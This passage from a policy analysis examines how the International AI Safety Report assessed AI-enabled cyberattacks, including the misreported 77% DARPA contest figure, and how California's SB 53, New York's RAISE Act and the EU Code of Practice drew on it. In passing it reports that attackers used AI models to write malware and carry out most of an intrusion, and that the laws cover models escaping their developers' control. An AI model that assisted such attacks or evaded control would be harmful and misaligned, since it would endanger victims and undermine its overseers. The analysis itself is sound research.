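| Autonomy | No published system had autonomously broken into a real network | Significant weaknesses in full attacks without human guidance | No reported end-to-end autonomous attack, but AI was automating more of the work | Some |
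| Real-world use | Attackers were beginning to use AI | State-linked and criminal groups were actively using it | Strong evidence of active use, with an uncertain effect on the overall scale of attacks | Large |
| Offence-defence balance | No conclusion, but attackers would probably gain under either of two conditions | Unclear | Uncertain, and partly dependent on policy choices | Very little |
| Advice to policymakers | No recommendations; restrict misuse without weakening defence | None on cyberattacks | No recommendations; the same dilemma, with a general call for balance | Very little |

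The change on autonomy is larger than it first appears. The January 2025 report found no published example of AI breaking into a real network by itself. The February 2026 edition said only that there were no reports of AI carrying out a whole attack by itself, which is much harder. An AI system that broke in alone and then handed over to a person would have contradicted the first statement but not the second.

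A lawmaker who read only the 2025 edition would have had an outdated view of who was using AI and how much of an attack it could carry out. That edition's account of how hard it is to restrict misuse without hurting defenders was still accurate.

### Publications since February 2026

Searches up to early December 2026 found no third Key Update and no date for the next full edition. The Australian government's page on the Second Key Update, revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, cites the February edition with an access date of 21 October. These sources are only indirect evidence that nothing newer had appeared, and the searches may have missed something.

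In 2025, the first update came out about eight and a half months after the full edition and the second about six weeks later. On the same timetable, two updates to the 2026 edition would be out by the end of November 2026. The 2025 updates were partly meant to fill the gap between editions, and in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio calls the first "a bridge" to the full report due before the AI summit in India. The Interim Report and both full editions came out shortly before international summits, so the date of the next edition may depend on when governments plan to meet.

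Without a newer edition or update, the Report's latest findings on cyberattacks rest on evidence that is now at least a year old. Bengio also co-chairs a separate UN panel that has published more recently, but a lawmaker who cites its documents is not citing the Report. The panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and its brief on the Hugging Face breach followed on 21 September.

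## How strong the evidence behind the findings is

The Report's evidence is strongest on whether AI can find flaws in software and weakest on whether AI has made cyberattacks worse. The evidence on whether attackers use AI is good, but most of it comes from a handful of companies. The most quotable statistic in the 2026 edition's cyber section is that an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in a contest, but this is wrong in several ways.

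Apart from academic surveys and policy papers, the cyber sections rely on four kinds of source.

| Kind of source | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Cybench, with its 40 professional puzzles | How many set tasks a model solves | Whether the model could attack a defended network |
| Contests | DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | How AI systems compare with each other or with people | Whether the result would hold under other rules |
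| Companies' misuse reports | Anthropic's report of an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work | That some attackers used AI, and for what | How many others did, and whether they needed it |
| Government forecasts | The UK National Cyber Security Centre's forecast to 2027 | What well-informed officials expect | Whether they are right |

A legislator mostly wants to know how much extra damage attackers do because they have AI. None of these sources measures that directly.

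### What the asterisk marks

Some references in the Report carry an asterisk. The First Key Update explains that these sources were either published by an AI company or are preprints with at least half their authors working for for-profit AI companies. In the cyber section of the 2026 edition, 32 of the 92 sources cited (35%) have the asterisk.

The International AI Safety Report relies much more on companies for its account of what attackers are already doing than for its general claim that AI helps people find vulnerabilities. The account of attackers cites five reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all marked with asterisks. The claim that AI did 80–90% of the work in a real intrusion comes only from Anthropic, whose model the attacker used. Only two of the seven sources for the general claim about vulnerabilities have an asterisk.

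Some reliance on company reports is unavoidable, because usually only the company that runs a model can see what its customers ask for. But outsiders can't check the records, and the company chooses which cases to publish. The company also can't see attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. An AI company looks vigilant when it announces that it has caught a hacker, and a security firm may sell more when its customers are worried. These incentives are reasons to want confirmation from someone else, though they don't show that any particular report is false.

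The asterisk is also an imperfect guide. A Google blog post and an Anthropic article have no asterisk in the First Key Update but have one in the 2026 edition. The later edition also marks reports by security firms such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, which fit the phrase "AI company" only loosely.

### How a test can make AI look too strong

The January 2025 edition warned that a model's training data may include a test's puzzles, or even their solutions. The model can then pass the test by repeating a published answer, even though it might fail a new puzzle of the same difficulty.

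The First Key Update gives an example from ordinary programming. On a popular set of software-repair tasks, researchers found that up to 35% of the text matched word for word, a sign that the models had memorised the problems. The overlap was only 18% on similar tasks from other tests. The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tried to avoid memorisation by making most of the flaws by hand, inspired by old ones.

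The competing systems also had the source code. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written partly by members of the winning team and of the company that organised the contest, analysed the contest's database. It reports that for 30 of the 63 planted flaws, the task also pointed to a recent change in the code. The changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while the largest program in the contest, Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines. A criminal gang attacking the freight company from outside would have no such pointer, and no source code to read unless the server ran open-source software.

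A high score in this contest is also not due entirely to AI, because older tools could have found some of the flaws. Programmers have long used fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes. Zhang and colleagues later found 34 of the 63 flaws in the laboratory using ordinary fuzzing without any AI, although they made this easier by aiming the fuzzers only at parts of the programs known to contain flaws.

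Still, the contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to language models. Some of these flaws could be reached only with inputs that had a complicated format or passed a mathematical check, which fuzzing's random changes almost never produce. But 15 of the 22 were in tasks that pointed the systems to a recent code change. A system could also score just by making a program misbehave, for instance by crashing it, and an attacker who can crash a server may still be unable to control it.

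### How a test can make AI look too weak

A model's score also depends on the instructions, tools and number of attempts that researchers give it. Researchers call the work of getting the best performance out of a model elicitation, and weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives examples. Meta had reported a 5% success rate on one kind of memory flaw and 24% on a harder kind. A Google team raised these rates to 100% and 76% with fairly simple changes to the software around the model. On an older set of hacking puzzles, researchers raised the best reported score from 40% to 92% in five weeks.

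Petrov and Volkov, who work at Palisade Research, had a similar experience with one of their own entries. In March 2025 they entered an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code in a contest called AI vs. Humans, and it solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. A week later, they entered it in a larger contest, Cyber Apocalypse, and it solved five of 62. About two-thirds of the new puzzles required the agent to interact with outside machines, which its software was not designed to do. Another team's agent solved 20, so a regulator who saw only the score of five would have badly underestimated what AI could do in that contest.

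Near misses, like GPT-4o's one-word error in its attack on a web server, have the same effect. In DARPA's contest, one planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run. Some systems produced an input that could trigger the flaw, but threw it away after one run without a crash. The organisers would have accepted the input because they ran each one 100 times by default.

Systems sometimes fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. Compiling Wireshark for the contest took about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues think this probably stopped two of the leading systems. They warn that a low score might reflect a lack of skill, an outage or a poor choice of strategy, and that no one can tell which from the contest's records.

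Access to source code helped the contest systems and full disks hurt them. Nobody knows which had the larger effect, so the measured score could be too high or too low. A single percentage is therefore a poor basis for a legal threshold unless the law also specifies how to run the test.

### AI's part in the threat trends

Tests can't show what AI has done to real victims, so Bengio and colleagues compiled a table for the 2026 edition. It lists four types of threat, how each changed between 2024 and 2025, and how much AI probably contributed to the change.

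| Threat | Trend | AI's part, as Bengio and colleagues grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Up | Very likely contributed |
| Influence operations | Steady at a high level | Likely contributed |
| Theft of data and login details | Up | Limited, and probably secondary to other causes |
| Developing new attacks | Up | Contributed, but probably secondary to other causes |

The two highest grades are for phishing and influence operations, which the cyber section does not otherwise cover. Bengio and colleagues include phishing only for comparison, and influence operations have their own section in the edition. They judge that AI has mattered less than other causes in ordinary hacking. A lawmaker who quoted "very likely" in support of a law on hacking would be misapplying a grade given to scam emails and fake videos.

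The table rarely supports a causal claim because it combines two facts that may be unrelated. For example, the security firm Dragos reported that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations had risen by 87% in a year, and other firms reported that some ransomware gangs used AI. To work out how much of the rise AI caused, a researcher would need to know how many attacks the gangs would have carried out without it. Criminals don't publish such figures, and there is no comparable group of gangs without access to AI. More people may have started carrying out ransomware attacks, or detection may have improved. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such sources "rarely allow for confident attribution".

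The table relies on companies even more than the rest of the section does. Of its 14 sources, 11 have an asterisk. The other three are the World Economic Forum, the office of the US Director of National Intelligence and the EU's diplomatic service. One Microsoft report appears in all four rows. The first row cites it for a 32% rise in attacks on people's accounts and for Microsoft's suggestion that the rise "may reflect" attackers' use of AI. Although this is only a suggestion, it appears in a column headed "Confirmed AI capabilities".

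The closest thing to a causal claim is a remark in the row on data theft that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's account of an attacker who relied heavily on its model, Claude, to write malware. This kind of claim is easier to support than one about a national trend, because investigators can look at what one person asked for and judge whether that person could have done it without AI. It is also close to what "uplift" means. But legislators can't work out from a few such cases how many attacks AI has added.

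### The 77% figure

The 77% started as 54 out of 70. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems in the final found 54 planted flaws between them and repaired 43. DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70, which gives 77% found and 61% repaired. An undated editor's note corrects the total to 63, which raises the rates to 86% and 68%. (DARPA's article at one point describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems found, but 43 out of 54 would be 80%.)

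The First Key Update mistakenly credits the whole result to "one AI system". The ACTION AI Institute, whose research one of the finalists built on, says the seven systems found the 77% collectively. The contest data in Zhang and colleagues' study support this. The winning system had 43 accepted proofs that a flaw existed, more than any other system, so it found at most 68% of the 63 flaws. About 31 of its repairs were correct, roughly half the number of flaws.

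The update's figure of 54 million lines of code comes from DARPA and probably includes some programs several times. The 24 programs that Zhang and colleagues list total a little under 10 million lines, and Wireshark alone appeared in seven challenges.

The 2026 edition describes the result twice. The body text repeats the mistake about a single system, but it makes clear that the contest's organisers had introduced the flaws and mentions that the systems could use conventional security tools. The version in the key findings, at the front of the section, is much worse. There, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent found 77% of "vulnerabilities in real software", and that this put it in the "top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams".

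The 77% figure covers only flaws planted in real software. The systems also found genuine flaws, 18 by DARPA's count and 25 by Zhang and colleagues' later count. The ranking is a bigger problem, because DARPA's final had only seven competitors, none of them human teams.

The ranking matches a different contest, AI vs. Humans, in which Palisade's agent solved 19 puzzles. Petrov and Volkov report that 403 teams registered and that the best AI team came 20th, which is in the top 5%. That team solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, or 95%, and the puzzles were not real software. Bengio and colleagues almost certainly combined results from the two contests, both of which they cite elsewhere in the section. The sentence in the key findings has no reference of its own.

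| Where the figure appears | Share found | Who found them | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's corrected results | 86% | Seven AI systems together | Planted flaws |
| First Key Update | 77% | "One AI system" | Planted flaws |
| 2026 edition, body text | 77% | "One AI system" | Planted flaws, plus some unintentional ones |
| 2026 edition, key findings | 77% | An AI agent that outranked most human teams | "Vulnerabilities in real software" |

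"Top 5%" is a flattering way to describe the Palisade result. Only 158 of the 403 teams solved any puzzles, and the best AI team was in the top 13% of those. Petrov and Volkov also chose puzzles that AI could work on without contacting other machines, to make it easy for AI teams to take part. The same AI team came 859th of the more than 8,000 teams that entered Cyber Apocalypse.

Neither contest tested whether an AI agent could beat hacking teams at finding flaws in real software, but an official who trusted the key findings might tell a parliament that one agent had beaten 95% of teams at it. The 95% claim is easy to quote, and it makes AI look like a better hacker than most experts, when the evidence was much more mixed. The finding that AI is good at discovering flaws doesn't depend on this claim, because other tests and real discoveries support it.

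### Governments citing themselves

The First Key Update relies heavily on the UK National Cyber Security Centre's forecast to 2027, which it cites four times in a single paragraph. The forecast is the only source cited for the claims that AI will almost certainly make attacks more effective and that defenders have less and less time to fix a disclosed flaw. It is also one of two sources for the claim that AI could make large-scale attacks cheaper and faster, and one of three for the view that the main near-term threat is people working with AI.

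The centre is part of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, so its forecasters may have seen secret evidence that academics have not. That could make the forecast better, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check. The International AI Safety Report introduces the test results that follow as "consistent with" the forecast. Those tests measure what AI can do, so they can't confirm a 95–100% probability about what attackers will achieve by 2027.

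If a British official cited the First Key Update for that near-certainty to justify a new cyber law, a member of parliament would see a reference to an international scientific assessment with an advisory panel from 30 countries. But the claim comes from the British government's own agency, and another British agency helps run the secretariat for the Update. The citation would make it look as if independent scientists had reached the same conclusion themselves, when they had only repeated it.

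Other governments could also end up citing their own agencies when they cite the report. The First Key Update cites the US Department of Homeland Security for the claim about cheaper and faster attacks. The 2026 edition cites two sources for its finding that AI has mainly sped up or enlarged existing kinds of attack, and one of them is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A European Commission official who cited that finding would be relying partly on the EU's own work.

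The claims may still be true, and there was some protection because panel members from other countries could object to a forecast when they read the draft. The problem is smaller in the 2026 edition, where the cyber section cites the British centre only once, for an older assessment from 2024. That assessment is one of 11 sources for the modest claim that AI can help at several stages of an attack. The section also cites the UK AI Security Institute three times, on testing methods and open-weight models. Officials can avoid the problem by citing the forecast directly and naming the agency that made it.

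### What a synthesis can be blamed for

The Report only summarises existing research, so it could not fill gaps in the evidence with new tests or interviews with ransomware gangs. It had to rely on what companies, universities and agencies had published. Excluding every source with limitations would have left little evidence on how attackers use AI.

Bengio and colleagues are also open about most of these weaknesses. They warn that tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. They didn't claim that AI had increased the overall number of attacks, although rising figures from several security firms would have made that claim seem plausible.

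This is a good defence of the weak evidence, but it doesn't excuse misreporting the 77% figure. The main job in summarising research is to report results accurately, and the International AI Safety Report got this one wrong twice, despite a review process with more than 100 contributors. The error is worse because the key findings come at the start of the section and the evidence gaps near the end, so a busy official is likely to read the number and miss the warnings.

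The mistake exaggerated what AI could do in 2025, but AI has improved a great deal since. Zhang and colleagues note that models from early 2026 were already much better at finding and repairing flaws. A lawmaker who relied on the 77% figure today might therefore, by luck, have a fairly realistic idea of AI's abilities.

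## Use of the Report by lawmakers in the United States

The misreported 77% figure came too late to affect California's law on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, about two weeks before the First Key Update introduced the figure. State lawmakers who wanted to cite the Report that summer had only the January 2025 edition, which called the cyber risks "growing but currently limited".

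In California, official papers behind the bill cite that edition on cyberattacks, but the law's findings and definitions do not mention it. In New York, a senator quoted it when speaking to the press about a bill that also does not mention it. The cyber wording in both states seems to come more from other bills than from the Report. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the two laws as the beginning of a state-led approach in the absence of federal legislation.

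### California's working group

In 2024 the California legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have set up a state board to oversee the developers of the most expensive models. Newsom vetoed it. His veto message appears in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might be justified but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a working group on the subject.

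In June 2025, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It takes most of its account of AI's abilities and risks from the January 2025 edition, which it calls "a high-quality international effort". It mostly uses the Interim Report's title, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, although the 96 experts it mentions are those of the January 2025 edition. The current title appears in the main text only with a definition of artificial general intelligence.

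Several people worked on both documents. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, and his colleagues Deborah Raji, Percy Liang and Dawn Song contributed to the January 2025 edition. Bengio and two other contributors to his report, Arvind Narayanan and Jessica Newman, reviewed the California draft. Because of this overlap, the working group probably understood the Report well, but its praise is not an independent endorsement.

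Bommasani and colleagues refer to the Report only in their introduction, and two of the references concern cyberattacks. In the first, they list cyberattacks among the malicious uses of AI. In the second, they sort risks by the strength of the evidence, placing scams, bias and privacy violations among the harms with clear evidence and "AI-enabled hacking" among those with "unclear but growing evidence". This is a fair summary of "growing but currently limited risks", though it shifts the doubt from the size of the risk to the quality of the evidence.

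The California report uses nothing else from the Report's seven pages on cyberattacks. A legislator who read only the California report would not learn that AI was better at working with source code than with live networks, or that restricting misuse could weaken defence.

The working group turned to AI companies for more recent evidence. OpenAI had rated the cyber risk of a new model as medium in February 2025. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold, and that a revised version might soon be able to cut the cost of serious cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. The Report's January 2025 edition included Google test results only for an older model, Gemini 1.5. The companies' documents were therefore more useful than the Report for judging the AI of mid-2025, although the companies were assessing their own products.

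The California report's longest discussion of network security is about a program that Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released in 1988. It was meant to count the computers on the internet but compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues argue that researchers had known for years about the kinds of weaknesses it exploited, and that governments missed an early chance to build in better security. They use the case to support acting on AI before the harm is obvious.

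The Report's larger contribution was to the case for transparency. Bommasani and colleagues quote its "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may impose useless measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. They recommend policies that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to publish information and report incidents. California's SB 53 requires both. The Report may therefore have influenced the kind of law California passed more than the definition of cyber harm.

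### A citation to page 72

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Unlike the working group, the committee cites specific pages of the January 2025 edition, on subjects including AI agents, computing power and loss of control. Its paragraph on cyberattacks cites page 72.

In that paragraph, the committee says that AI can find and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously, help with large-scale operations and lower the technical barriers for attackers. It adds that malicious groups, including state-sponsored ones, could use these abilities against critical infrastructure such as power grids. The paragraph is the most specific use of the Report's cyber findings in the California documents, and the Report supports much of it.

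But the committee left out every finding that made the risk look smaller, such as that attackers still needed expert knowledge and that there was no published case of AI breaking into a system autonomously. An Assembly member who read only the committee's paragraph would have thought AI was more capable of carrying out cyberattacks than the Report had found.

Later in the analysis, the committee explains why a law on frontier models should cover cyberattacks. The working group had recommended focusing on "marginal risk", meaning the danger AI adds beyond what older technology, such as search engines, already allowed. The committee argues that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write the malware and find the weaknesses by itself. The committee cites no source for this claim, which goes further than the January 2025 edition did on the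 point where that edition was most cautious.

The citation also came too late to have shaped the definition, which others had already drafted and negotiated; the committee was using the Report to justify it. The committee was analysing a version of the bill from 5 September that already contained the cyber wording. It names SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report as the bill's inspirations, and describes how legislators had narrowed several definitions to meet opponents' concerns.

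### The cyber wording of SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term determines which cyberattacks the framework must cover.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's database copy of the enacted law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

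For a risk to qualify under the law, the model must also do one of three things in that incident. The first is to act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and, in doing so, carry out a cyberattack or something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The second is to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the third is to escape the control of its developer or user.

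A model that helps a person make a biological weapon can meet the definition, but a model that helps a person hack cannot meet it under the cyber provision. If the gang that attacked the freight company had used AI to write its program and then directed the attack itself, the provision would not have applied, even if the losses had passed $1 billion. Yet the First Key Update considered people working with AI the main near-term threat.

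The law's definitions do not include "cyberattack". A court might have to decide whether the word covers secretly copying data as well as shutting down a power station, though the high damage threshold would make many such disputes irrelevant. The law also excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form and from lawful federal government activity. It excludes harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

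Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about harm from a catastrophic risk within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. But unauthorised access to the weights is a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury.

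### What carried over into the law

The Report does not appear in SB 53's findings or definitions, but finding (j) closely resembles it. In that finding, legislators express concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the three risk categories in the Report's January 2025 edition. The finding's examples, "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", appear in the same order in the working group's list of risks with unclear but growing evidence.

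The cyber phrase almost certainly passed from the international assessment to the state law through the working group, though the law's text in AGORA does not name the assessment. Another finding, on building "a robust and transparent evidence environment", repeats one of the group's key principles nearly word for word. Legislators also name the group in one finding and its report in another. A California State Senate press release describes the bill as drawing on the group's recommendations.

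However, the finding takes only a phrase from the Report. It keeps some of the Report's caution, since legislators write of "concern" that AI "could" have such capabilities. It doesn't describe how AI helps attackers or which attacks AI can carry out, and it has no counterpart to the definition's requirement that the model act without meaningful human supervision.

The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to obey the law. The department must consider technological developments, "scientific literature" and accepted standards, so it could use the Report. The required review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the cyber wording, so new findings about cyberattacks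 would not lead to a review of that wording unless legislators chose to reopen it.

### New York's RAISE Act

State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2025, two months after the first full edition of the Report. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no findings section and does not mention the Report or contain the word "cyberattack".

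It defines "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, that a developer's model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting "with limited human intervention" in a way that would be "a crime specified in the penal law" if a human did it. That crime must require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A destructive hack would presumably qualify because it is a crime.

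"Limited" intervention is a looser condition than California's "no meaningful" oversight, so the New York bill could have covered an attack in which people made a few decisions. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities would count as a cause only if they had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". This test is close to what researchers mean by uplift, though nothing in the bill suggests that the drafters took the idea from the Report.

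The California and New York definitions are similar enough to suggest a common template. Both depend on whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it, and both set the damage at about $1 billion. In one passage, the California committee describes damage to "rights in money or property", the New York bill's phrase. Lawyers often borrow from other bills, and this probably explains the definitions better than any reading of the scientific evidence does.

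Gounardes used the Report to promote the bill in the press release *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), which says the Report "recently warned" that near-future AI might lead to large-scale effects on jobs, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks" and loss of control. The California working group used the same list, but presented it as risks with incomplete evidence rather than as a warning about the near future. The press release cites none of the Report's other findings on cyberattacks.

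Gounardes and Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, repeated the quotation in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, a joint statement attacking President Donald Trump's attempt to stop states from regulating AI. The US government, whose policy they were opposing, had helped to review the Report.

An official statement of the bill's purpose addresses cyberattacks more directly but is vaguer about its sources. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes its claim that AI companies, leading scientists and "international bodies" are preparing for AI that can carry out "devastating cyberattacks". The passage probably comes from the memorandum that sponsors file with a bill. The scientists it mentions might include the Report's writers, but the quoted words do not name any document or give evidence, so they do not count as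 a citation.

### California's text moves to New York

The bill passed both houses on 12 June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the compromise replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's provisions.

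Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

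*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version also aligns "some key definitions" with California's. The sponsor's press release on the December signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate), already uses California's term "catastrophic risk" where the original bill had "critical harm". If New York adopted California's definition as well as its term, its law now has California's narrower cyber provision, and any connection to the Report is more indirect.

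New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce the law, make rules and publish an annual report on AI safety. Its staff could cite the Report's latest edition in any of that work, though nothing in the descriptions of the law suggests that they must.

### Grades for the state documents

The four levels apply only to laws and preparatory documents, so the press release has no level. The table includes it because it is the clearest use of the Report in New York.

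| Document | Date | Use of the Report on cyberattacks | Level of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, for the California working group | June 2025 | Hacking listed among risks with unclear but growing evidence | Cited for a cyber finding |
| Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, on SB 53 | September 2025 | Page 72 cited for AI's hacking abilities | Cited for a cyber finding |
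| SB 53 as enacted, findings and definitions | September 2025 | Similar phrase, through the working group | No citation found |
| RAISE Act as introduced | March 2025 | None | No citation found |
| Gounardes, press release | June 2025 | "AI-enabled hacking" quoted as a warning | Not graded |

These grades do not cover the amended RAISE Act or its sponsors' memoranda. They also do not show how often the Report appears in congressional bills and testimony, federal agencies' publications, or other states' bills, such as the one Illinois legislators were considering in 2025.

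The citations in the table are to the January 2025 edition because all five documents predate both Key Updates. Even the New York amendments were pending in the legislature in early January 2026, about a month before the second full edition came out. American legislators therefore settled most of this wording before the Report found "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored hackers were using AI.

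### The missing American nominee

The list of nominating countries in the February 2026 edition does not include the United States or give a reason for its absence. The US government may have refused to take part, withdrawn its nominee or let the seat lapse, and each would imply a different attitude to the Report.

Federal policy had changed. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety was no longer in force, and Berman and Oberfield report that on 11 December 2025 Trump issued an order warning states that they could be sued for regulating AI. A government with these priorities might not want its name in a publication about AI risks. This is only an inference from the timing, though. The United States could have opposed state AI laws and stayed on the panel, since membership doesn't commit a government to anything.

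The effect on state lawmaking may be small, because California got its cyber phrase through academics who had worked on the Report and then advised the governor, and academics can do that without a federal nominee.

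## Use of the Report in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Yoshua Bengio, the Report's chair, also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the Report's January 2025 edition, was one of his vice-chairs. The final version of the code's safety and security chapter, from July 2025, does not mention the Report. An earlier draft mentioned it, but not for any finding about cyberattacks.

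The chapter's definition of cyber offence seems to come from the EU's AI Act, which predates the Report's first full edition. The British government publishes the Report and runs its secretariat, but that does not show whether British lawmakers rely on the Report.

### The AI Act and the argument from dates

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

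EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles but create no duties of their own. The recital on systemic risks, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, first lists "major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors" and serious consequences for public health and safety. Legislators also wrote that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and named offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and operational use.

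The first full edition of the Report came out on 29 January 2025, six months after the Act took effect. The Interim Report came out earlier, in May 2024, but the European Parliament had already approved the Act's text in March. The Report can therefore confirm that legislators were right to worry about offensive cyber capabilities, but it cannot have been the source of that concern. An official today can fairly cite the February 2026 edition as evidence of the risk when defending the recital, but not as evidence of how the recital came about.

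An edition of the Report cannot be the source of a definition written before that edition was published. A later definition might come from the Report, but it might also come from many other documents, and only a citation or distinctive shared wording can show which.

Publication dates are also a slightly too strict test. The January 2025 edition was completed on 5 December 2024, and an EU nominee sat on the panel that commented on its drafts. Bengio and Privitera knew its contents long before the public did, and both were drafting the EU's code that autumn, so some of the findings could have reached the other drafters early.

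### Who wrote the Code

The AI Act sets out companies' obligations only in broad terms. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety and security chapter addresses four obligations for the most advanced models: testing them, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the models from theft and tampering.

Signing the Code is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs write that they assumed only about 5–15 companies would have the systemic-risk obligations that the chapter covers.

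The link to the Report was looser than Bengio's name on the cover suggests. His working group dealt with technical ways of reducing risk. A definition of cyber offence belongs with the work of a different group, which Matthias Samwald chaired and which dealt with identifying and assessing risks. Rishi Bommasani, of the California working group, was a vice-chair of a group on transparency and copyright.

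A phrase in the Code could also have come from any of the drafters' many other sources. By the third draft, they had received 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

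### A reference that came and went

Flynn's *First Draft Released of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, released the first draft on 14 November 2024. The Interim Report had been public for six months by then, but the drafters did not name it.

The Act requires codes of practice to take "international approaches" into account, and the conclusion of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists several: the G7 countries' code of conduct for AI developers, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the Bletchley Declaration, and the work of governments and standards bodies. Oddly, the list includes the declaration from the Bletchley summit but not the scientific assessment that governments commissioned there.

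The Interim Report appears in the next draft, which the Commission published on 19 December 2024. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has a new section on how to decide whether a risk is systemic. One consideration, called "coverage", is whether the risk is "sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks and guidance". The drafters give four examples of such documents:

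- the G7 code of conduct
- the Interim Report
- an interim report by a UN advisory body on AI
- an OECD paper on future AI risks, benefits and policy

The drafters write that they used these considerations to choose their list of systemic risks, which begins with cyber offence. The Interim Report therefore played a part in the selection of cyber offence, but a very small one. The passage contains no finding from the Interim Report about cyberattacks, and the same four documents support the whole list, which also includes discrimination and large-scale manipulation. On the four levels of use, this counts as "cited only in general".

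The Interim Report would also have been weak support for that draft's wording on "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The report recognised the risk, which was all the drafters needed for the coverage test, but expressed doubt that AI could yet carry out sophisticated attacks.

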